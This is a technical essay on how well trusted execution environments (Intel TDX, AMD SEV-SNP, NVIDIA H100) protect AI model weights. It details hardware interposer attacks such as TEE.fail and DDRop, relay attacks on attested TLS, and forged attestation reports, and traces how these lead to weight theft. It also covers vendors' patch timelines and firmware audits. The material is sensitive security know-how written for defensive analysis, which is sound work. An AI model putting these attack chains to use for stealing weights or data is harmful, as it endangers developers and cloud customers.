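The driver is another source of risk. In May 2026, NVIDIA fixed 14 driver flaws. The worst, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*, could let an attacker run code or steal data. These were not firmware flaws, but the driver holds the keys that protect traffic to the GPU, and its installation files include the GSP's firmware. A developer therefore has to keep the driver up to date to protect both the keys and the firmware.

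No publicly known flaw in the H100's FSP, GSP or SEC2 firmware lets a host read weights from protected memory, but few outsiders have been able to look for one.

### Models on several GPUs and the newer Blackwell chips

The study tested a single H100, but the largest models do not fit in one GPU's memory, so its tests cover only some of the ways developers run them. Later software can assign all eight H100s in a server to one CVM. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but not traffic between the GPUs (Nertney and Mandakolathur). During inference, the GPUs mainly exchange intermediate results, although a program may also copy weights between them. An attacker who could tap the connections between GPUs could read that data.

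Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, can encrypt the connections between up to eight GPUs in one CVM. NVIDIA also designed it to encrypt the PCIe connection in hardware and to let the GPU read a CVM's private memory directly. Staging buffers would then be unnecessary, and queue information would no longer have to be stored in memory that the host can read, which could fix several of the leaks the researchers found.

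The direct connection needs support from the processor, the GPU and their software. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's release notes for driver version 590 still listed only staging buffers for Hopper and Blackwell. In February 2026, Linux gained initial support for encrypting the PCIe connection. Until the rest of the software is ready, Blackwell GPUs still depend on staging buffers to move data.

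Blackwell also changes some of the closed firmware. The driver's source suggests that SEC2 can now start the GSP, which was the FSP's job on Hopper. The direct connection adds another trusted component inside the GPU, and this component authenticates the device and helps set up the encrypted link. The researchers tested neither change. Their study covered only Hopper with AMD processors, while Apple and Google's new platform combines Blackwell with Intel TDX.

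## Attacks that work even if the firmware is correct

In September 2026, researchers forged an attestation report on an up-to-date Intel TDX server by fitting a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. The attack exploited a weakness in server memory encryption that Intel's engineers had acknowledged in 2021, and did not exploit a mistake in Intel's firmware. Attacks like this suggest that closed firmware may be less of a problem than weaknesses in publicly documented designs.

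### Why server memory encryption is deterministic

Intel's older TEE technology, SGX, first ran on ordinary PCs, where it protected a small area of memory. *SecScale* (2024) explains how this worked. The processor kept a counter for each block of data and increased it at every write. The counter was an input to the encryption, so writing the same value twice produced two different ciphertexts. The processor also linked the counters in a tree and kept the root on the chip. If someone put an old block back into memory, the processor detected it because the block's counter no longer matched the tree.

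This check ensures that a read always returns the latest value written to that address, a property called freshness. It adds memory traffic because the processor has to fetch parts of the tree as well as the data. Each extra level of the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight but adds to this traffic, according to *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Intel engineers that the company first published in 2021. Server TEEs had to protect up to 1 terabyte instead of 512 megabytes, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues). At a factor of eight per level, that would have taken about four more levels.

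Intel therefore dropped the tree for servers, which Johnson and colleagues describe as a "performance vs security trade-off". A TEE limited to 512 megabytes would be of little use for a model with hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

Intel's servers now encrypt memory with AES-XTS, which is deterministic, so the same 16 bytes at the same address always produce the same ciphertext until the key changes. AMD's memory encryption has the same property, which the Heracles attack exploited from software. Intel (2026) calls AES-XTS a codebook. Someone who watches memory traffic for long enough can build a dictionary for each address that matches ciphertexts to known values. The encryption keeps data confidential only from an attacker who sees the ciphertext once, for example by capturing the contents of memory after a forced restart.

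The table compares the protection against physical attacks that Intel's two papers describe.

| Protection against physical attacks | SGX on PCs | TDX, default mode | TDX, optional integrity mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping data confidential | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Detecting altered data | Yes | No | Partial |
| Detecting old data (freshness) | Yes | No | No |

The optional mode stores a 28-bit check code with every 64 bytes. An attacker who restores an old block together with its old code still passes the check, so this mode does not provide freshness either.

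### Reading keys from the memory bus: TEE.fail

An interposer is a device that fits between a memory module and its socket, where it can record or alter the traffic. By October 2025, researchers had published two interposer attacks on servers with DDR4, the previous generation of memory. WireTap recorded the traffic and extracted an SGX attestation key, using equipment that cost about $1,000. Battering RAM cost less than $50 and made two addresses lead to the same place in memory. Intel's firmware checks for such overlaps when the server starts, but Battering RAM created them afterwards (Keysight, 2025). According to the WireTap team, WireTap mainly broke confidentiality, while Battering RAM mainly broke integrity (The Hacker News, 2025).

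TEE.fail, which followed later that month, extended the WireTap method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. It targeted a small Intel program that holds the processor's certification key. The program uses this key to certify the quoting enclave, which signs attestation reports.

TDX needs at least eight memory modules, and the researchers could watch only one channel. They worked out which addresses that channel carried and changed the operating system to put the program's data there. They also kept emptying the processor's caches, which forced the data to travel over the bus. When the program signs something, it fills a table in memory with precomputed values, then looks up entries chosen by parts of the secret key. Because the encryption is deterministic, each lookup shows the same ciphertext as the entry it came from. The researchers matched lookups to entries and recovered the key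 from a single signing operation.

Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Schneier writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's kernel, which a server's operator already has.

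The machine had the status "UpToDate", so a key service that requires current firmware would have accepted it. With the stolen key, the researchers could sign any SGX or TDX report from any computer. They also took a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a GPU in another machine and presented it as their own. This let them run two applications, including a chat interface for a language model, outside any TEE while passing NVIDIA's attestation.

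The attack did not require the GPU's signing key. The customer normally relies on the program in the confidential virtual machine (CVM) to confirm that the GPU is attached to the same server. With a forged TDX report, an attacker can pass off a program that skips this check as the one the customer trusts.

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from the OpenSSL encryption library running inside a confidential virtual machine (CVM). AMD's ciphertext hiding did not prevent this because it has no effect on a device attached to the bus.

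The dictionary method works much better for stealing keys than for stealing weights directly. A 16-byte block can hold eight 16-bit weights, which have far too many possible combinations to list. But an attacker who has the right key does not need to read the weights from the bus.

### Discarding writes: DDRop

In TEE.fail, the researchers only eavesdropped on memory traffic, and their second-hand equipment worked only if they slowed the memory down, which an observer might notice. The September 2026 attack, DDRop, changes the memory's contents while the bus runs at full speed. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists $159 of parts for one device, not counting research and assembly. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system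 with an interposer.

The device causes an error in a write command and then blocks the signal that would report it. The memory module discards the command, and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded. The old data stays at that address and still decrypts correctly. Without a freshness check, the processor cannot detect that the data is old.

On TDX, DDRop targets the page tables, which map each address in a CVM to physical memory. The TDX module creates a new table by writing empty entries. DDRop discards these writes, so the table keeps entries the attacker prepared earlier. The attacker's own CVM can then reach any address in the server's memory, and this step worked every time.

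The researchers used this access in two ways:

- **Reading another customer's CVM.** In TDX's default mode, they switched on debugging by scrambling part of the victim's records, as in the attacks on AMD's PSP, and copied the victim's memory in plaintext. They restored the original records afterwards.
- **Forging an attestation report.** They started an altered CVM of their own and overwrote its measurement with that of a trusted one. The TDX module then issued a valid report containing the false measurement. This also worked in the optional integrity mode, because the attacker's CVM and its records share one key.

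Intel publishes the source of the TDX module, but neither an audit nor a reproducible build can show whether the memory kept what the processor wrote. DDRop is therefore good evidence that closed firmware is not the main problem when an attacker can open the server. An attacker without physical access cannot use an interposer, however, and would need a flaw such as RMPocalypse, which requires only control of the hypervisor.

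### How a forged report leads to the weights

Suppose the developer stores its encrypted weights in the cloud, and its key service accepts any genuine Intel processor that reports running the approved program. A thief buys a suitable server and uses TEE.fail to extract the processor's certification key at home. The thief creates a key pair and signs a report containing the approved program's measurement and the new public key. The thief also obtains a genuine report from an H100 elsewhere to satisfy the GPU check.

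The key service finds that everything matches, so it uses the thief's public key to encrypt the key to the weights, then sends it. If the thief also has a copy of the encrypted file, they can now decrypt the weights without having touched the servers that run the model.

With DDRop, the thief needs access to a TDX server with the interposer installed. The thief starts an altered virtual machine there, gives it the approved measurement and requests the key. A genuine processor signs the report, so checking the signature more carefully would not help.

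TEE.fail is the greater danger if the key service accepts processors from anywhere, because an attacker then needs only one compromised processor. The developer can prevent this by listing the individual processors that may receive the key. Intel's certificate ties the stolen signing key to the processor it came from, so a report signed with that key would not match the list. The list does not stop DDRop on a server that the developer has approved.

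### Attested TLS can connect the client to the wrong machine

The developer and the TEE also need a connection that nobody else can read. Internet services generally use TLS, a public protocol in which the two ends first agree on secret keys in a handshake. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, so the client can check that the other end is a TEE before sending it anything secret.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, found that an attacker can relay such a report from another machine. They examined designs that send the report during the handshake and tie it to the connection in one of seven ways, for example by including the server's public key or a random number chosen by the client. They used ProVerif, a program that analyses protocols mathematically, to prove all seven insecure. None of the seven includes a secret that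 only the two ends of that connection share.

In a relay attack, the attacker connects to the real TEE and passes its attestation report to the client, while completing the client's handshake in the TEE's place. The client verifies a genuine TEE's report but encrypts its data for the attacker. If the developer sent its weights or the key to decrypt them over such a connection, the attacker would receive them.

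The attacker first needs the private key that the TEE uses for its connections, and researchers disagree about how hard that key is to get. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, argues that getting it takes a physical attack, barring bugs in the customer's program and unknown flaws in the TEE. Sardar and colleagues reply that poor random numbers may also make the key predictable. They cite a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random values while signalling success. The Staleus attack, which requires only control of the hypervisor, could have a similar effect. Sakurai's assumption therefore seems too narrow for a developer whose adversary controls the host.

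The flaw has a severity rating of 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for Fabricked, and Sardar and colleagues conclude that attested TLS is one of confidential computing's weakest links. The scores are a poor basis for comparing it with other weak points, because TEE.fail has no score even though it lets an attacker forge any report without first obtaining a secret from the victim's machine.

Protocol designers can fix this flaw without new hardware. If the TEE sends its report after the handshake, the report can include a value derived from the connection's shared secrets, which makes it useless on any other connection. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, written for the security company Anjuna, Van Lare (2026) stresses that the flaw does not affect the hardware's root of trust. He recommends checking attestation before providing any secrets. The key-release example follows this order, and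 its broker encrypts the weights' key with the public key in the report. A thief who relayed the report could not decrypt the weights' key without the matching private key.

Products have been slow to change. The researchers first notified a vendor in October 2025. In September 2026, the company Privasys switched to performing attestation after the handshake. That month, the researchers still considered systems from Meta and Edgeless Systems vulnerable. The Meta system processes WhatsApp users' AI requests, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

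Repairs can easily fall short, as one did at Cocos AI, the first vendor to publish an advisory. The company announced in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that tying the attestation report to the connection's own keys had "fundamentally closed this vector". In August 2026 it published two more advisories about its attestation, both rated 9.1 for severity.

### The vendors exclude physical attacks

Intel and AMD did not dispute the TEE.fail results. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. AMD gave the same answer about physical memory aliasing, the method behind Battering RAM, in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists several generations of affected Xeon processors and repeats that physical attacks are out of scope.

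The vendors' technical documents are consistent with this position. In 2021, Johnson and colleagues stated that the server version of SGX would not detect an attacker using hardware to alter data or replace it with an older copy. The vendors also have no easy fix. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that a microcode update could not change the encryption engine in existing processors. Programs can add random values to sensitive data at each write, which makes dictionaries less useful, but this takes extra memory and does not stop an attacker from discarding writes.

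AMD does sometimes patch firmware flaws that can be exploited through physical access. In December 2025 it released updates for one that could let an attacker run code on the PSP, even though AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* places that attack outside the threat model too.

The exclusion of physical attacks is harder to reconcile with how companies sell TEEs. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all promote TEEs for servers at the edge of a network, often in remote places where physical access is a leading threat. None of the three states the exclusion prominently. The article also reports that more than a dozen other organisations gave confusing, misleading or false assurances. It quotes a security veteran named Moore, who said protection against physical access was "the entire point".

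According to the technical documents, the TEE protects a developer's weights from whoever controls the software, as long as someone trustworthy guards the hardware. A developer who read only the marketing could easily conclude that the weights are also safe from the owner of the building where the hardware is kept.

### How far guarded data centres solve the problem

Guards help only if the developer knows that its model is running on a guarded machine. An ordinary attestation report does not say where a machine is, as *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out. Several schemes now add this information:

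- **AMD's VLEK** is a signing key that AMD issues for a particular cloud provider's machines. It works only with SEV-SNP.
- **Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements** are signed statements that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define a format for them, which covers SGX and TDX.
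- **TEE Anchor** lets any organisation issue such certificates for Intel, AMD and Arm processors. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel's technologies.
- **Proof of Cloud** is a shared register of processors and their locations. Members may have to inspect a machine in person, and a majority must approve each entry.

All these schemes rely on an organisation to keep attackers away from its machines. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach a machine that the organisation manages. How much a developer gains from them therefore depends on who controls the building that houses the machines.

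**On its own site**, the developer employs the guards and knows which processors it bought. A key service that accepts only those processors would reject a report forged with a key from someone else's machine. But someone could have copied a processor's key before delivery, so the developer should reset the attestation keys on arrival. The developer's own technicians and contractors remain a risk, because DDRop needs only one brief visit and the attacker can do the rest in software. Searching servers for unfamiliar boards would help, although the DDRop paper warns that someone could also swap in modified memory modules during transport.

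**In a rented cloud**, the provider employs the guards, so the developer has to trust the provider, which the TEE was supposed to make unnecessary. An ownership certificate identifies the company but doesn't remove the need to trust it. The TEE still narrows the threat, because an interposer attack requires both physical access to the server and control of the host software. Large providers can give these two kinds of access to different people, which protects against a single dishonest employee but not against the provider's management or a government that orders the provider to cooperate. De Meulemeester and colleagues list legally compelled access among the ways an attacker could reach a server.

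**On a customer's premises**, the customer controls the building, the host software and the staff who service the machines. A dishonest customer could install an interposer and take as long as necessary to make it work. The interposer would not give direct access to the GPU's memory, which is in the same package as the GPU, but the customer could attack the CVM that receives the key and decrypts the weights. NVIDIA announced this arrangement for Google's Gemini models, and it exposes the developer most to the attacks that Intel and AMD exclude. A list of approved processors would not help, because the customer's machines have to be on it. An ownership certificate would not help either, because it would correctly name the customer, from whom the developer wants to hide the weights.

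## How quickly vendors repair flaws and whether a customer can tell

AMD sent server makers the first firmware that stops the Fabricked attack in November 2025, but it did not announce the flaw until April 2026. During those months, a developer could have released the key to its weights to a vulnerable server without knowing that there was anything to check. Researchers published another attack, Mior, in November 2026, while AMD was still preparing part of the repair.

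### From a researcher's report to a new version number

Researchers at ETH Zurich reported Fabricked to AMD on 3 August 2025. The repair then took four steps to reach customers:

1. AMD put the fix in its platform firmware, a package of start-up code and PSP firmware for one generation of processors. It sent server makers the package for Zen 5 on 26 November 2025, 115 days after the report. The packages for Zen 3 and Zen 4 followed on 2 and 15 December.
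2. Each server maker had to build the package into BIOS updates for its own motherboards. AMD refers customers to the server maker for these updates.
3. Cloud operators had to install the update and restart their servers, which interrupts any confidential virtual machine (CVM) that the operator cannot move elsewhere.
4. After the restart, the server's attestation reports showed new version numbers. AMD's advisory gives the lowest safe number for the SEV firmware, the PSP's program for SEV-SNP: 29 on Zen 3, 28 on Zen 4 and 5 on Zen 5. On Zen 3, a "mitigation bit" in the report must also show that the fix is active.

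A developer can add these values to its release policy, and its key service will then refuse any machine that falls short.

Outsiders can only partly follow the second step. For RMPocalypse, MiTAC Computing lists the affected platforms and the BIOS versions that contain the fix. *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, from the German server maker Thomas-Krenn, lists updates for each processor generation "if available". Neither list shows a cloud customer what its provider has installed. Tom's Hardware advised customers to ask their provider about the Fabricked fix, but the attestation report is better evidence for a developer that does not trust the provider.

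Some repairs also require the customer to act. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that customers with virtual machines on AMD's Zen 5 chips had to patch their operating systems and then stop and restart the machines. The three flaws could leak data between programs in the same virtual machine.

AMD published its Fabricked advisory on 14 April 2026, 254 days after the report. It had released the last fix, for an embedded processor, the day before, so it may have been waiting for that fix. The secrecy gave server makers and cloud operators time to update before attackers learned of the flaw, but it also kept developers from knowing which version to require. A developer that always required the newest firmware would have been protected once its provider had updated, even without knowing about Fabricked.

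### How long recent repairs took

The release dates in this table come from vendors' advisories and press coverage, and most of the report dates come from the researchers. Dashes mark missing dates.

| Flaw | Reported to vendor | Fix released | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD microcode signature flaw | September 2024 | 13–16 December 2024; Zen 5 planned for April 2025 | 3 February 2025 |
| StackWarp (AMD) | – | Microcode 14 July 2025; some platform firmware 15 December 2025 | January 2026 |
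| Fabricked (AMD) | 3 August 2025 | 26 November–15 December 2025 | 14 April 2026 |
| BreakFAST (AMD) | 26 September 2025 | 26 November–15 December 2025 | 12 May 2026 |
| Running code on the PSP with physical access (AMD) | – | 10 November–15 December 2025 | 11 August 2026 |
| Mior (AMD) | – | SEV firmware 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for December | By 13 November 2026 |
| Skyfall (AMD) | – | Microcode 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for November | By 13 November 2026 |
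| Five flaws in the TDX module (Intel) | 2025 | – | 2026 |
| VBIOS debugging flaw (NVIDIA) | – | – | September 2025 |

AMD can repair a flaw fairly quickly. It released the first BreakFAST fix, in the same package as the Fabricked fix, 61 days after Giersfeld and colleagues reported the attack. They then agreed with AMD to keep the attack secret until 228 days after the report. Other repairs take far longer. AMD took two years to repair a flaw it learned of in 2023, according to heise online's *AMD plugs security leaks in crypto coprocessor and TPM*.

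The microcode signature flaw shows that a repair can reach some customers late. According to SecurityWeek, AMD was told of the flaw in September and sent server makers a fix in December. But AMD did not list Zen 5 as affected until 7 April 2025, two months after it had published the flaw, and the fix for those chips was still due later that month. The repair also made later microcode updates harder to install. Operators can normally load new microcode while a server is running, but on older BIOS versions this now causes an error, so they have to update the BIOS first.

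Readers can learn little from these dates about how quickly vendors repair flaws they find themselves, because outsiders do not know when those repairs began. Thomas-Krenn's *Security Advisories for AMD-SB-3029* describes one such flaw, a microcode bug announced by AMD on 11 November 2025 that could make a CVM use outdated records of where its memory is. The table also has too few dates for Intel and NVIDIA to compare them with AMD.

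Intel faces similar delays. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 11 November that Intel and AMD had disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software. Some of the two companies' fixes were still pending or unavailable.

Operators often use severity scores to decide which fixes to install first, but the scores can be misleading. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* rates the flaw behind Staleus only 4.0 out of 10 and notes that an attack depends on precise timing, but the researchers' attack worked every time. An operator that installed the highest-rated fixes first would get to this one late.

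### Whether the August firmware stops Mior

The Hacker News reports that AMD lists SEV firmware for Mior dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers platform firmware in December. Operators can install SEV firmware without waiting for a new BIOS, so if the August version is enough on its own, they could have protected their servers three months before the attack became public.

AMD's dates do not show whether the August firmware alone protects a server against Mior. The SEV firmware performs the initialisation that Mior attacks, so a new check there might detect the redirected writes. For StackWarp, operators needed only one of AMD's two fixes, either microcode or platform firmware. But AMD repaired Fabricked, which also misdirected the PSP's writes, in platform firmware and listed no separate SEV firmware fix. Platform firmware might also be the better place to lock the routing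 settings that Mior changes. A cautious developer would treat a server with only the August firmware as vulnerable until AMD confirms that it is safe.

A vendor's first fix for a flaw may be incomplete. *SKYFALL* reports gaps in AMD's mitigations for the Transient Scheduler Attacks, which became public on 8 July 2025, so a fully updated server could still have leaked data. The researchers also recovered decrypted microcode patches. An attacker could compare such patches to learn what AMD had repaired, then target operators that had not yet updated.

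### How a key service can refuse unpatched machines

An AMD attestation report gives separate version numbers for the PSP's boot loader, the PSP's operating system, the SEV firmware and the microcode, and the developer has to check the right one for each flaw. On Zen 5, the same package fixes Fabricked and BreakFAST, but AMD's advisories identify the Fabricked fix by the SEV firmware's version and the BreakFAST fix by the PSP operating system's version. Operators can update the SEV firmware separately, so a developer who checked only that version could accept a server that still has an old PSP operating system.

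AMD does not always change a version number when it fixes a flaw. On Zen 3, it left the boot loader's version number unchanged when it stopped attackers with physical access from running code on the PSP. A separate bit in the attestation report shows that fix. For the microcode signature flaw, some platforms needed new SEV firmware as well as new microcode before their attestation reports could show the fix.

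Firmware version numbers are useful to a customer only if old firmware cannot successfully report a newer version. AMD's PSP derives its usual signing key from a secret in the chip and the firmware's version numbers, so old firmware cannot compute the key for a newer version. AMD issues a certificate for each combination of chip and firmware versions. Intel ties its processors' certification keys to versions in a similar way.

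This stops an operator from hiding that it has postponed an update, but it does not stop attacks that work on current firmware, such as Mior and TEE.fail. A key stolen with TEE.fail becomes useless once the developer requires newer microcode, but the thief can repeat the attack on the updated machine.

An operator could install new firmware, obtain the key to the weights and then return to the old version. AMD's processors can block this, but only after the hypervisor commits the new firmware. Operators may have a legitimate reason to delay that step, since they may need to undo a faulty update. The attestation report lists the committed version separately from the current one, so the key service should check both.

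A vendor can revoke certificates by publishing a list of those that customers should no longer accept. This is the right response to a key stolen from one processor, but the vendor first has to learn of the theft, and someone who buys a server and extracts its key at home has good reason to keep the theft secret. Revocation is poorly suited to a flaw that affects a whole generation of processors, because customers would also reject patched machines unless those machines had new certificates.

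A check can also be too strict, as it was when it rejected the H100s with repaired memory. NVIDIA advised customers to confirm with their security teams that the cause was harmless. If such false alarms are common, staff may get used to overriding the check.

All four mechanisms work only before the key service releases the key. If a flaw becomes public while the model is running, the weights are already in the server's memory. The developer can send its program a shutdown command, but a hostile operator can block the command and keep the CVM running while it attacks.

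### SGX.Fail and what has changed since 2022

A machine using Intel's older SGX technology could count as trusted long after researchers had shown how to break into it. In August 2022, researchers published ÆPIC Leak, an attack that read secrets from SGX programs. Later that year, *SGX.Fail*, by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, examined how two products handled such flaws: the film player PowerDVD and Secret Network, a blockchain with private transactions. Vulnerable machines had remained in the trusted state for months. Van Schaik and colleagues used one to extract the master key that could decrypt the network's private transactions.

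Both companies could refuse vulnerable machines, but that would shut out users who could not get a BIOS update or did not know how to install one. If they accepted the machines, attestation would not protect much. According to *SGX.Fail*, Intel's long update schedule and the need to install updates manually had pushed vendors into accepting weaker security.

Key services now have more control over when they stop accepting old firmware. Intel's certification service offers an early and a standard version of its list of acceptable firmware. The early list commonly changes on the day Intel discloses a flaw, and the standard list changes about six weeks later. A key service that does not choose gets the standard list, so it may keep accepting vulnerable machines for those weeks. AMD's advisories now give the minimum values for each processor, which developers can apply on the day of publication.

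Cloud operators can probably install updates faster than home computer owners, but they still need server makers to supply the updates. If a developer switches to the early list on the first day, few of its rented servers may therefore pass.

### Flaws that vendors cannot or will not fix

Intel disclosed a flaw in its Management Engine, CVE-2019-0090, in May 2019 and released firmware updates. In March 2020, the security company Positive Technologies reported that the mistake was in the engine's boot ROM, which no update can change. When the engine starts, other devices can briefly access its memory before the protection switches on. Intel's update blocked one way of exploiting this, but Positive Technologies warned that others might exist.

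The engine is formally outside the TDX trusted computing base, so this flaw did not break TDX. A similar flaw in a component that creates attestation keys would be much worse. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Buhren, Jacob and colleagues disturbed the power supply of AMD processors so that the PSP's boot ROM accepted their own firmware. They could then use the secrets they extracted to derive valid signing keys for any firmware version, so raising the minimum version would not keep out such an attacker. The developer would have to refuse the compromised chip, if it knew which one that was, or refuse the whole generation of processors.

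Older hardware may also lack the feature that a repair needs. AMD's fix for one information leak works only with SEV-SNP, which processors older than Zen 3 do not support. Owners of those processors received general security advice instead.

Vendors leave some other flaws unfixed because they consider them outside the product's threat model. Physical attacks are the best-known example, but AMD also excludes some attacks that a hypervisor can carry out entirely in software. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* (2026) concerns features that cloud operators use to share a processor fairly among customers, for example by dividing the cache or measuring each customer's memory traffic. Researchers showed that a malicious hypervisor could use these features to learn what a CVM was doing. AMD offered no fix and advised developers to write code whose running time and memory accesses do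 not depend on secret values.

This advice is reasonable for a small piece of code, such as the routine that decrypts the weights, but harder to follow across an operating system and all the software that runs a model. The developer also has to rely on its own programmers to follow it, because AMD will not release a firmware fix that the key service could require.

AMD described PowerHooK, an attack that measures power use to extract encryption keys, as another way of exploiting known vulnerabilities. But AMD also pointed to a SEV-SNP setting that limits the hypervisor's access to power readings. A developer can protect itself by requiring that setting.

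### Choosing between an outage and a known flaw

Suppose a developer rents 1,000 AMD servers, and the Mior flaw becomes public 45 days before the complete fix is running on them. Shutting down the service would cost $2 million a day, or $90 million over the 45 days. The developer estimates that a theft of the weights would cost it $3 billion. On these figures, it should shut down only if doing so would lower the chance of theft by more than 3 percentage points.

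It could also refuse to release new keys but leave the running servers alone. If 1% of them crash each day and cannot get the key again, 36% will be out of use after 45 days, and the average loss of capacity over that period will be about 20%. If revenue fell in proportion, the cost would be about $18 million, which would be worth paying if the measure lowered the chance of theft by 0.6 percentage points.

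This compromise works better against Mior than against most flaws, because the attacker has to interfere while SEV-SNP is starting. If a server started normally, the operator would have to restart it to carry out the attack, and would lose the weights in its memory. The restarted server would need the key again, and the key service would not release it. The compromise would protect much less against BreakFAST or Staleus, which a hypervisor can launch while the model is running.

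The developer still has to judge whether someone had already tampered with the servers. An intruder who learned of Mior from the November publication could not have used it on them before then. But a state might have found the flaw years earlier, and a dishonest provider could have started every server with the attack in place. In either case, the weights could already have been stolen, so waiting for the fix may be pointless.

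If the developer fears the provider, it should also consider keeping its next model off the unpatched servers and running only an older model on them. That would preserve some of the revenue while exposing less valuable weights.

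## What inspecting the firmware would add, and what developers can do without it

Google has examined the firmware behind confidential virtual machines (CVMs) three times, once with AMD's help and twice with Intel's. Each time, its engineers found at least one way for a malicious host to defeat the protection. These reviews are the best measure of what inspection can add, because the vendors let skilled engineers see their code.

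### What the Google reviews found

| Firmware | Time | Access | Confirmed flaws | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP (published 2022) | Several months | PSP source code, production chips, AMD's engineers | 19 | Physical attacks; weaknesses of deterministic encryption |
| Intel TDX 1.0 (2023) | Nine months | Source code before release, Intel's engineers | 10, the worst rated 9.3 out of 10 | Microcode, MCHECK source and circuit designs; no test machines |
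| Intel TDX 1.5 (2026) | Second and third quarters of 2025 | Source code, a test server, Intel's engineers | 5, the worst rated 7.9 | MCHECK source, the program that manages migration, leaks through memory access patterns |

AMD fixed all 19 flaws, which ranged from misused cryptography to memory corruption, according to Forshaw (2022). *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing Security Review* (Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues, 2022) describes one that could have exposed a decryption key on its way into a virtual machine. The flaw affected an older mode that the same firmware supports. The hypervisor could deactivate the virtual machine just before its owner's key arrived, and the PSP would then write the key to memory in plaintext.

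The worst flaw in TDX 1.0 was in a loader that mishandled interrupts, which let untrusted code run with the loader's privileges. SoS-VO's *Google Audit Finds Vulnerabilities in Intel TDX* reports that only two of the ten flaws were memory errors and that mistakes in logic were the most common kind. The audit allowed Intel to fix all ten before it released the processors.

The worst flaw in TDX 1.5 was in live migration, which moves a running CVM to another server. Swidowski and colleagues found that the host could interrupt the TDX module while it was importing the CVM's settings, then start the ordinary setup of the same CVM with debugging switched on and another setting deliberately invalid. The module stored the debugging setting, then returned an error for the invalid one without undoing the change. When the import resumed, the module did not check the settings again, so debugging stayed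 on and the host could read the CVM's memory. A single server could act as both sender and receiver.

Anyone could have found this flaw, because Intel had already published the code, according to Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*. The paper also reports that Microsoft's researchers had reviewed most of the TDX code over four months, ending with two weeks of intensive work on site. Publishing source code lets experts inspect it, but someone still has to pay them to do so.

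In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* announced several more flaws in TDX firmware that could let a privileged host bypass attestation checks or decrypt a CVM's memory. *All Your Secrets Belong To Us* (Dohrmann, 2024) presented exploits for two bugs in AMD's SEV-SNP two years after Google's review. Each review removed flaws that an attacker could have used, but there is no sign that reviewers are running out of flaws to find.

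These results make the short list of known flaws in NVIDIA's GPU firmware less reassuring, because few outsiders have been able to read that firmware. When experts could read firmware that AMD had kept closed, they found 19 flaws within months.

### Early warnings about AMD's design

Cohen and colleagues also described much of what the ETH Zurich researchers would exploit from 2025 onwards. They showed that a single uncontrolled write to the entries protecting the Reverse Map Table could switch on a CVM's debugging and defeat SEV-SNP. AMD closed the routes Google had found to such a write, but RMPocalypse and Fabricked used new ones.

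The routing problem behind Fabricked was also partly visible in 2022. Google's team found that the PSP's memory requests followed routing rules set by the BIOS, so the hypervisor could make the PSP read a CVM's records from a device under the attacker's control. AMD's fix checked that the routing was locked and that addresses led to main memory. But Fabricked later showed that SEV-SNP could be started with unlocked rules. The fix may not have covered the table's initialisation, or may have checked a different lock.

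Google's team needed more than source code to find the routing problem. It plugged a programmable card into a server to imitate a malicious device and worked with AMD's engineers. Cohen and colleagues concluded that the firmware met a high security standard, but called sharing more information about system design "the only way to truly audit and build trust in a system".

Inspection would therefore help most if the reviewers also had hardware documentation and test machines, and if the vendor responded to each weakness they found by looking for related ones. A one-off release of source code would help much less.

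### From readable source to a running chip

Even if an auditor reads all the source code of a firmware component and finds nothing wrong, the customer still has to establish that the chip is running that code and that no other code can interfere with it.

Some checks can begin without source code. Paradžik, Derek and Horvat (2024) built a mathematical model of SEV-SNP's software interface and proved that most of its critical secrecy, attestation and freshness properties hold. They also found that messages between a CVM and the PSP are not tied to a particular platform, which makes attacks possible in the model. But the proof does not establish that AMD's code implements the interface correctly.

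Compiling can introduce errors that are hard to see in the source. In the TDX module, a routine that fills memory used an instruction that changes a processor register, but the version 1.0 source did not declare this change, so the compiler could generate code that relied on the register's old value. Intel corrected this in version 1.5, and Google's reviewers then found similar omissions in other routines. A reproducible build would show whether a vendor had signed a binary made from different source, but it would not reveal this kind of error, because everyone who compiled the code would get the same faulty binary.

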